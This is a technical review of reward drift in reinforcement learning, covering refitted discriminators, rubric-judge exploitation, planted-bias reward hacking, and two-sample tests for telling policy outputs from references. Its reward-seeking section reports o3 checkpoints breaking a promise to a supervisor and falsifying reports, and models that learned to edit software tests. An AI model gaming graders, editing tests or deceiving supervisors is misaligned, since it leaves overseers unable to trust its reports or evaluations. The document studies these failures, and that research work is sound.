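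Old answers make the reward steadier but less accurate. In the length example, suppose the policy has just swung from 70% long answers to 10%, and half of the policy answers in the discriminator's batch are old. The mixture is 40% long, the same as the human answers, so an ideal discriminator scores everything 0.50. The policy now writes far too few long answers, but the reward gives it no incentive to write more of them. Ma and colleagues prove that old answers improve the reward if they reduce its noise by more than the error they add. Limiting the memory to 16 steps helps keep that error small.

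In one run with 748 updates, the researchers tested the discriminator on new pairs of answers just before each refit. Its accuracy fell below 50% six times when its training data contained only current answers, and once when old answers were included. Accuracy below 50% is the same warning sign as an AUC below 0.5. Refitting evidently replaced one long overshoot with a few brief ones.

The discriminator's accuracy averaged about 90% in both versions. It could still usually pick out GPT-5 Chat's answer, so although the policy improved, it did not come close to matching its teacher.

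### When the scores are nearly equal

GRPO learns from differences between the scores in a group of answers, but training a discriminator doesn't guarantee such differences. A discriminator much stronger than the policy might give eight answers scores between 0.001 and 0.003, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would amplify those gaps even if they were mostly noise. Damani and colleagues omit this division, so the policy learns very little from such a group.

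The balance between the two models therefore matters. Chi and colleagues normally warm up both models first, training the policy to imitate the teacher and the discriminator to tell their answers apart. With both warm-ups, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 on their main test. Skipping the policy's warm-up reduced the score to 49.7, which they attribute to the policy's early answers being too easy for the discriminator to recognize. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up reduced it to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from imitation without any RL. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator also lowered the score, from 48.9 to 47.8. Bou and colleagues, however, found that larger discriminators helped, so the right size probably depends on the task.

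Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, trace part of the problem to the Bradley–Terry loss that Chi and colleagues use. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2. If two policy answers both score 0, the average loss is 0.127. If they score −1 and 1, the mean is still 0, but the loss rises to 0.181. For a given mean, the loss is lowest when all the policy's answers score the same, which is the worst case for GRPO.

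In practice the scores don't collapse completely. Cui and colleagues examined 192,000 groups from a run of Chi and colleagues' method. In about 8.5% of them, the spread of scores was less than 15% of the spread across all groups at that step. This share was about the same early and late in training. In a test on another model, sampling 16 answers per prompt instead of 8 only reduced it from 8.0% to 6.8%.

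Cui and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the scores in each group toward the spacing of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. They also raised the size of each standardized score to the power 1.5 while keeping its sign, which turns 0.5 into 0.35 and 2 into 2.83. After these changes, the share of groups with a very small spread of scores fell below 2%, and in all of those groups the eight answers were identical. A 3-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers rose from 25.1% to 45.3%, and human comparisons also showed an improvement.

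The penalty's obvious weakness is that it forces scores apart whether or not the answers differ in quality. Cui and colleagues show that the resulting rankings hold up better when they add noise to the scores, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. The penalty on its own also lowered quality from 48.4 to 47.5 after one pass through the data, and helped only after a second. The judges' and people's verdicts on the finished models are better evidence that the combination works.

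### Faster image generators

Image generators usually start from random noise and remove it in dozens of steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDMD*, trained versions that need only two or four. Their method combines imitation of the original model with RL. It uses a discriminator that they keep refitting to distinguish reference images from generated ones. The discriminator also scores images that are still partly noise. These scores were unreliable early in training, so the researchers relied mostly on imitation at first.

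On DPG-Bench, which tests how well images match detailed prompts, the four-step version of SD3.5 trained with imitation and RL scored 84.65. The original model scored 84.55 with 40 steps, and a four-step version trained with the same kind of imitation but no RL scored 82.38. In a separate comparison, the discriminator's reward alone gave 84.06, which is below the original's score, and adding two frozen scorers, HPS and CLIPScore, raised it to 84.65.

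RL on a frozen scorer alone, HPS, raised the HPS score from 0.282 to 0.324, but CLIPScore and a measure of image quality both fell, and parts of the images became blurry. Those runs also left out the imitation, so they don't isolate the effect of freezing the scorer rather than refitting it. They do suggest that a frozen scorer can be useful as a small addition to a reward that keeps the images realistic.

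### How far retraining prevents reward hacking

Chi and colleagues report that training with their refitted discriminator showed "no sign of reward hacking". In nearly all comparisons with the untrained models and with imitation alone, people preferred the answers of the models trained this way more than half the time. These results are a large improvement over those with their frozen discriminator.

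Even so, Chi and colleagues overstate how well their method preserves each model's original answer length. On the main test, the original models averaged 322 to 345 tokens per answer, while the five models trained with the refitted discriminator averaged 372 to 439. GPT-5 Chat averaged 329, and models trained by imitation alone stayed close to that. The claim is roughly true on some of the other tests. Chi and colleagues also chose which checkpoints to report partly by requiring an acceptable length, so other checkpoints may have produced longer answers.

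Video provides a clearer counterexample. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, first trained a small video generator against a frozen reward model. Over 1,000 updates, the average score rose from 0.64 to 0.74 while the share of videos with noticeable motion fell from 68% to 28%. They then refitted the reward model throughout training, and the generator still collapsed. The share of videos with noticeable motion rose to 90% by step 300, then fell to 19% by step 750. With a higher learning rate, the share fell from 84% to 17% in 100 steps. Independent measures of consistency between frames improved during the collapse because the frames of a still video are identical.

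Su and colleagues blame the target score of 0.9 in the generator's loss. The reward model could barely distinguish real videos from generated ones and gave both about 0.55, so the generator could never reach the target, and training kept pushing it in whatever direction the weak signal indicated. Their method, CORE, instead compares each generated video with a real one for the same prompt. It stops pushing for a higher score once the generated video scores as high as the real one, which happened on 44% of the generator's steps. GRPO, with its rescaling, has no such stopping point. CORE also pulls the generated videos' internal features toward those of the real ones.

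CORE makes another change that addresses a basic weakness of discriminators. A classifier that learns only to separate real from generated videos can give a dull, shaky real video a high score. Su and colleagues therefore add a third class of real but poor videos:

loss = softplus(s(generated) − s(good real)) + 0.5 × softplus(s(poor real) − s(good real))

Here s is the score before conversion to a probability, and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ). The softplus term is small when the good video scores well above the other. The model now has to learn about quality as well as origin, so it still has something to learn when the generated videos become hard to recognize. But the third class apparently wasn't enough to prevent the collapse. Su and colleagues write that CORE differed from the collapsing runs only in the generator's objective, which implies that those runs also included the poor videos.

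With all the changes, more than 80% of the videos had noticeable motion, and the overall score on the VBench benchmark rose from 83.96 to 84.92. Image sharpness and subject consistency between frames fell somewhat. The comparison runs lasted only about 100 generator updates from a shared checkpoint. CORE's long-term stability remains unproven, because one of the earlier runs took hundreds of updates to collapse.

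## Drift against judges and rubrics

A rubric replaces the question of how good an answer is with smaller yes-or-no questions for a judge. This makes the score easier to inspect, but a policy can still raise it without writing better answers. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may leave out something important. A more accurate judge can fix the wrong marks, but it still won't score what the rubric leaves out.

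### From marks to a reward

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever at home, and the rubric has four criteria:

- gives a dose of paracetamol based on the child's weight (weight 4)
- names at least three warning signs that call for a doctor (weight 3)
- uses plain language (weight 2)
- recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children (weight −1)

An answer that gives the dose in plain language, names two warning signs and doesn't recommend aspirin should get (4 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.7, where the 1 is for not recommending aspirin. If the judge accepts two signs when the rubric requires three, the answer gets 1.0, and adding a third wouldn't raise the score.

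The same answer could also ramble for three pages and misstate what causes a fever, and it would still score 1.0 because no criterion covers length or causes.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much the judge matters by training the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with two different judges. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with open weights. The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

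On the starting policy's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it mostly erred by giving undeserved credit. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

The panel is a less reliable standard than this comparison suggests. When the researchers compared each model's marks with those of medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts met and unmet criteria equally, and the strong judge scored 80. The panel's main advantage is that it combines three models from different companies, none of which the policy has been optimizing against. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and this gap of about five points on ordinary answers led to very different training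 runs.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of what the policy had recently learned was real. Every 25 training steps, they looked for newly credited criteria, which the training judge marked as met at that checkpoint but not at the one before. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

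Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. The training judge credits criteria 1 to 4 at step 100 and criteria 1 to 9 at step 125, so criteria 5 to 9 are newly credited. All three panel members reject criteria 5 and 6, two reject criterion 7, and all three accept criteria 8 and 9. The exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%. If criteria 5 and 6 each had a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 1, the rate would be 10/13, or 77%.

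Criterion 7 doesn't count against the policy, even though most of the panel rejected it, so the rate is a cautious estimate. Criteria 1 to 4 don't count either, because the judge had already credited them, rightly or wrongly.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, though these policies got higher rewards from the panel.

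The rate is a share, so it can rise because real improvements become rarer, even if the policy isn't finding more ways to fool the judge. The reward levels are therefore better evidence of drift. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. In science, the panel's reward rose from 0.30 to 0.36, then barely changed. Both runs fit the definition of proxy drift, but the harm was mostly wasted training, with only a small loss of quality by the panel's measure.

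HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, gave a similar picture.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain, though it still finished well above the starting model. Mahmoud and colleagues report the loss as a quarter, but the 19% is calculated from their own scores. The policy trained with the strong judge improved until about step 350 and then held steady.

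### How judges get criteria wrong

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They sorted these into three kinds of error, which the fever rubric can illustrate:

- **Partial credit (36%).** The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some of them, such as naming two warning signs out of three.
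- **Reading between the lines (35%).** The answer tells the parent to follow the packet, and the judge credits it with giving a dose by weight.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer discusses when to call a doctor in general terms, and the judge credits it with naming specific signs.

The grading instructions explicitly required the judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing, except for lists of examples. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of grading by rubric rather than from weaknesses specific to one model.

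The mix also suggests that the policies produced more of the vague, nearly sufficient statements that judges already accepted too easily, rather than discovering a major new exploit halfway through training. However, the categories couldn't reveal cases in which the panel was wrong, because GPT-5.4, a panel member, explained each error under instructions that assumed the training judge had been fooled.

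### What a better judge doesn't fix

The strong judge's medical run showed low exploitation and a lasting gain on HealthBench. But when the same three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts if they used the rubric and the starting model on 78.4% if they didn't.

The graders without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

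| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Conciseness fell by almost three points, and average answer length rose from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% went to being correct or avoiding a fault. It's much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could be misleading or bloated. The reward formula allows negative weights, but the rubrics in these training runs had none.

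Training changed the answers accordingly. The share of inclusion criteria that the panel considered met, weighted by importance, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For safety disclaimers alone, the share rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, while for criteria about correctness and avoiding faults, it fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Answers that met more inclusion criteria also tended to contain more false claims than other answers to the same prompt, but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher. They seem to have contained more errors mainly because they were longer and contained more claims overall.

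This matters for interpreting the table, because the graders without a rubric still had detailed instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions somewhat favored the starting model's style. The loss of correctness is a real concern, since more false medical claims are harmful whatever share of the answer they make up. But people who value thoroughness might dislike the new answers less than the panel did, and the experiment did not have humans compare the two models' answers.

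A HealthBench score has the same limitation as the training reward, since it also comes from a rubric. The researchers graded the strong-judge policy's answers to HealthBench questions both with the rubric and with an overall rating that didn't use one. The rubric score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, but the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A higher HealthBench score can show that a policy has learned more than how to fool its training judge, but not that its answers have improved in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

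The overall rating fell less with a stronger judge. In the medical runs, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even in the strong-judge science run, graders without the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers only 37.6% of the time.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between rubric design and lower quality as a correlation. To test whether rubric design lowers quality, they would have to change the balance of the criteria and train again. They also ran each configuration only once.

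### Longer runs with no protection

Yang and colleagues found a larger decline when they trained Qwen3 models for 600 steps with the standard method. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the gold score. Every 20 steps, both judges graded answers to questions from outside the training set, with medical questions from HealthBench-Hard and science questions from ResearchQA.

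With the 8-billion-parameter policy, the gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two grew from 29 points to 44. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to roughly 46% by step 600. Smaller policies followed the same pattern. The late scores below are averages over steps 400 to 600.

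| Policy size | Medical gold, peak | Medical gold, late | Science gold, peak | Science gold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

A peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, so it probably overstates the best true score a little. This could explain part of the medical declines of three to five points, but not the science declines of 16 to 22 points.

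The training judge's mistakes almost all favored the policy. By the end of training, it wrongly rejected at most 3.1% of criteria that the gold judge accepted. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, it accepted about 40% of all criteria even though the gold judge rejected them.

Late in training, the answers had become templates, made up largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. These can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" with little content. Many rubrics share generic criteria like this, so a single template can earn points on thousands of prompts. In the science run, every late answer reached the maximum length, so some of the lost quality may come from answers that ended mid-sentence.

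Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift the whole gold curve up or down and couldn't turn a rise into a fall. They acknowledge that the curves can't rule out a judge whose errors change with the policy. Many biases could produce such errors. For example, a judge that dislikes long answers would give lower and lower scores as answers grew, even if their content stayed equally good. The templates are better evidence that the answers really got worse.

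The gold judge also graded by rubric, so it could miss the kind of quality loss that Mahmoud and colleagues found in their strong-judge run. The rise before step 240 may therefore overstate how much the answers improved.

The two papers support each other less than they might seem to. Both come mainly from the company Scale AI, use GPT-4o-mini as a training judge and draw their rubrics from the same collection, RubricHub. Yet science performance fell only slightly in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge run and collapsed in Yang and colleagues' runs. The policies, training settings and test questions all differed, so we can't tell which of them explains the gap. Yang and colleagues were mainly testing a remedy that randomly leaves out criteria during training, and these runs served as the comparison.

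### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody has a complete list of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this by adding a bias on purpose:

proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge. The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried four features: particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer itself and a rigid three-part format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bonus on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

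The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, where the proxy score kept rising while the clean score leveled off or fell. The two exceptions were blessing phrases in instruction following and the three-part format in health answers. The researchers suspect that the policy seldom wrote these by chance, so training had little to reinforce.

Some shortcuts took much longer than others to catch on. To explain this, the researchers used an odds ratio to measure how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 30% of other answers contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.3/0.7), or 0.58. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

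| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Shortcuts that often appeared in good answers tended to spread sooner. This makes sense because GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. A blessing phrase is reinforced by its own bonus and by the good content that appears with it. Self-praise gets the same bonus but tends to appear in answers that otherwise score worse. With only six runs, though, the odds ratio could reflect another factor, such as how common each feature was at the start.

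The onset steps are approximate. Each marks when the shortcut's share of top-scoring answers and the gap between the scores had both passed certain thresholds. For the format bias, different thresholds gave onsets from step 301 to step 443. The format bias was also the only shortcut that spread slowly after its onset. Even when asked directly for the three-part format, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 barely changed how quickly the format spread after onset.

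The planted biases also reduced performance on separate benchmarks. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the starting model scored 31.7, and training without a planted bias raised this to 33.3. The biased runs ended between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8 and clean training reached 47.4. Self-praise brought the score down to 36.1. The policies that learned particular words or blessing phrases finished at 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the starting model but without most of the gain from clean training.

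Much of the damage did not show up on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. The policy that learned self-praise while training on instructions scored 10.5 there, compared with 10.3 for the starting model, although its IFBench score had dropped by eight points. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers, and the researchers suspect that this judge also favors some of the same habits.

The experiment gives unusually clear evidence that a judge's bias can cause drift, because the researchers knew exactly what bias they had added. It is weaker evidence of how quickly drift happens in practice. A task counts as completed when the clean score exceeds 0.5, so a single stock phrase could add as much reward as completing a task, and most real biases are probably weaker. The clean judge is also a language model and has its own biases.

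### Fixed shortcuts or a model of the grader

The stock phrases and templates in these experiments look like fixed habits. A policy can acquire them without representing the judge, because training makes high-scoring text more likely. A more capable policy might instead infer its grader's criteria and adapt when they change.

During training, the policy sees only the question, not the criteria, so it could gain a lot by guessing the rubric correctly. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in the prompt, the panel gave even the starting model's medical answers 0.75, compared with 0.25 without them. They also base a diagnostic, the self-internalization gap, on this comparison.

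Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI studied this possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call it reward-seeking, where a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), contrasts this with narrow habits, such as always marking difficult software tests to be skipped. Both can raise the score, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

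The researchers changed what a model believes about its grader to see whether its behavior would change accordingly. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while the company's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

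grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap would be zero for a model with a fixed habit, since it would use comprehensions equally often in both cases, and negative for a model that followed the company's leadership.

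The documents had to include an opposing party, since in early experiments that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers also did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize the test and change its behavior.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader instead. They attribute this mainly to weak training, because the original model already favored the grader.

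The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run, with no safety training, for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader gap grew during the run, though the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks and clear on others. Gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to every preference in the documents.

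A test of honesty gave more striking results. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then received a task it couldn't complete without it. This time the documents described one party as rewarding task completion by any means and the other as rewarding honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty |
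|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. It already broke the promise about 87% of the time before training on any documents, so documents favoring completion didn't make it less honest. Its behavior changed when it was trained on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. The checkpoints differed in a similar way in a second test, where the model could falsify official reports.

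Training that rewards cheating can also increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to edit software tests instead of solving the problems. The average grader gap was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

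The results fit the prediction from *Physics of RL* that varied training favors reward-seeking, but they don't test it, because the researchers didn't compare runs with more and less varied training. All the o3 evidence comes from one run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the models didn't always recall the planted beliefs while working. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find a recipe that worked reliably, so a gap near zero on a new model could mean that it doesn't seek reward or that the method failed.

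The connection to rubrics is also indirect. Redwood's models learned from software tests, and the experiment didn't include the small policies that drifted against rubric judges. Ordinary reinforcement is enough to explain those policies' templates and stock phrases. If larger policies learn to model a rubric judge, correcting one of its biases might help only briefly, because the policy could look for whatever the corrected judge rewards.

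## Testing whether outputs can still be told apart

A policy's outputs may still be easy to distinguish from the references even when the discriminator used in training can no longer do so. Training raises that discriminator's score, which reflects only the differences it can detect. For example, the logistic discriminator of Wiliński and colleagues depends on the average of each feature, of its square and of its product with every other feature. Once those averages match those of the references, the discriminator can do no better than give every answer 0.5.

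Suppose half the reference answers have 400 tokens and half have 600, while three quarters of the policy's answers have 500, an eighth have 300 and an eighth have 700. Both sets average 500 tokens and have the same average squared length. A discriminator of this kind, given only length, would score every answer 0.5. But no length appears in both sets, so a more flexible classifier could separate them perfectly.

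Retraining the discriminator doesn't make it a good test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) warn in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* that a discriminator trained alongside an image generator may overfit to that generator's particular artifacts. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) report in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* that text tuned against some detectors keeps stylistic traces that other detectors find. Researchers therefore need tests that are independent of training.

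### The best any test could do

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose 50% of people's chat messages begin with a lowercase letter, 20% of a policy's do, and the messages are otherwise alike. The distance is then 0.3.

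This distance sets a limit on every detector. If a text is equally likely to come from either source, then according to *Who Wrote This?* (2026) the lowest possible error rate is

(1 − total variation) / 2

In the example, that is 35%. The best strategy is to guess "person" for lowercase openings and "policy" for the rest, which is right 65% of the time.

A similar limit applies to AUC. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of detection methods, credits it to Sadasivan and colleagues:

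AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where TV is the total variation distance. For a distance of 0.3, no detector can have an AUC above 0.755. Researchers can also use the formula in reverse. If a classifier reaches an AUC of 0.755 on a large sample, the distance must be at least 0.3, however crude the classifier is.

Both limits apply to a single text. A detector can do much better with several texts from the same source. In the example, counting lowercase openings would identify the source correctly about 85% of the time from ten messages and 96% from thirty. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance between groups of independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the groups grow, unless the two sources are identical.

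A test that looks at outputs one at a time can therefore miss a difference that is obvious across a batch. A person could easily have written any one of the ominous stories from Damani and colleagues' judge-trained policy, but a large collection in which more than half are ominous doesn't look like human work.

### Fitting a fresh classifier

Nobody can calculate total variation for real text, because there are too many possible texts. The most direct substitute is to train a new classifier to tell the two sources apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab label equal numbers of real and generated examples, shuffle them, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two sources are identical, the accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n held-out examples. With 400 held-out examples, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy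 above about 54% would be significant at the 5% level.

Small tests often miss real differences. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, then under Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation the test would detect the difference about 26% of the time with 100 held-out examples, 64% with 400 and 94% with 1,000. Holding out more examples leaves fewer for training, which can make the classifier less accurate.

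A new classifier needs new samples from the policy's current checkpoint, on prompts the policy hasn't trained on. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also suggest comparing generated examples with both the training references and a held-out set. If the model has memorized its training references, its outputs would match them much better than they match the held-out set.

A newly trained classifier can also be too sensitive to be useful. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested generated pictures of bedrooms and faces, every test could separate even the good-looking ones from real photos almost perfectly, because the generators had left faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels. The researchers then ran the tests on features from a network trained to recognize objects in natural photos, and the results began to distinguish good generators from poor ones. The checkerboard patterns are a failure if the goal is undetectable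 images, but they may not matter if the images only need to be attractive.

But an accuracy near 50% can mean that the classifier's input left out the difference or that the classifier had too little data to learn it.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

Another option is to calculate a distance directly from features of the outputs. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) describes a popular choice, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), as the largest difference in means over a class of functions. Each function is a smooth way of scoring an output, and MMD is the difference between the two sets' average scores under the function that makes this difference largest.

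In practice, a formula for the similarity of two outputs, called a kernel, gives the answer without a search:

MMD² = average similarity within the references + average similarity within the policy's outputs − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

In the lowercase example, two messages can be given a similarity of 1 if both or neither open in lowercase, and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.50 among people's messages, 0.68 among the policy's and 0.50 between the two, so MMD² is 0.50 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the policy raised its share of lowercase openings from 20% to 35%, halving its gap from people's 50%, MMD² would fall by three quarters, to 0.045. Percentage changes in MMD² therefore overstate changes in behavior.

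The MMD value depends on the chosen features and kernel, and it has no natural unit. MMD can also be less sensitive than a newly trained classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared five pairs of categories of machine-learning papers, with 500 trials for each pair. A small neural classifier detected the difference every time. The full version of MMD detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair, and a faster version in 24% to 97%. On photos of facial expressions, though, the full version did as well as the classifier.

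### When distance and quality disagree

Wiliński and colleagues tracked MMD² and AUC while training Qwen and Gemma with retrained discriminators, using references from either GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2. Half the runs began with the original model and half with a version already fine-tuned to imitate the references. The win rates, measured before and after RL, are against the original model.

| Run | MMD² | AUC | Win rate |
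|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPT-5.1 references, original model | 0.0650 to 0.0199 | 0.831 to 0.684 | 72.1% after |
| Gemma, GPT-5.1 references, original model | 0.1543 to 0.1384 | 0.810 to 0.796 | 51.7% after |
| Qwen, DeepSeek references, original model | 0.0280 to 0.0062 | 0.723 to 0.639 | 71.7% after |
| Qwen, GPT-5.1 references, fine-tuned | 0.0075 to 0.0236 | 0.522 to 0.539 | 79.0% to 85.8% |
| Gemma, GPT-5.1 references, fine-tuned | 0.0047 to 0.0079 | 0.531 to 0.519 | 50.1% to 61.8% |
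| Qwen, DeepSeek references, fine-tuned | 0.0073 to 0.0112 | 0.610 to 0.579 | 56.1% to 66.6% |

Training the original Qwen model made its answers both better and more like the references. With GPT-5.1 references, MMD² fell by 69%. The answers could still be told apart from the references, because an AUC of 0.684 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.21. For Gemma, MMD² fell by only 10%, the AUC stayed near 0.8, and the win rate was too close to 50% to show improvement.

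In all three runs that started from fine-tuned models, the win rate rose, but the answers moved further from the references as measured by MMD². In the Qwen run with GPT-5.1 references, MMD² roughly tripled, partly because answers grew somewhat longer. These models had already learned to imitate the references fairly closely, and further training evidently made their answers more appealing to the judge without making them more typical of the references.

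The opposite also happens, as with Damani and colleagues' discriminator-only stories, which kept close to the human mix of features but barely improved.

The two measures of likeness also sometimes disagree with each other. In two of the fine-tuned runs, MMD² rose while the AUC fell slightly toward 0.5. MMD can detect differences in a distribution's shape that the logistic discriminator can't. Each refit of the discriminator also gives half the weight to data from the start of the run, so it isn't a fresh classifier.

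Both measurements use the same eight features as the reward, so neither could detect a new pattern in the outputs that those features don't capture. The kernel's width also changed between evaluations, so small changes in MMD² are hard to interpret. The tripling is more convincing than the smaller increases in the other two fine-tuned runs.

### Judges and human raters

Researchers can show a model judge or a person two outputs and ask which is real. Wang and colleagues used both kinds of judge to evaluate Turing-RL, their June 2026 method for training a simulator of a particular user. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was first fine-tuned on real messages. The training judge was the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

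In one training example, a chatbot had explained rain and offered to say more about the water cycle. The real user replied, "is it safe to drink the rain". The simulator wrote, "What is the water cycle?" The judge labeled the simulator's reply a perfectly logical follow-up but rated it 3 out of 7, slightly favoring the real reply, mainly because this user types in lowercase and often leaves out question marks.

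The researchers tested the results with a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 360 human raters. Each rater read a user's history and tried to pick the real reply from a pair. For each model and type of conversation, the researchers collected 600 choices covering 100 users. The table shows how often people picked the simulator's message, with margins of error of about 5 points.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
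|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then RL for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

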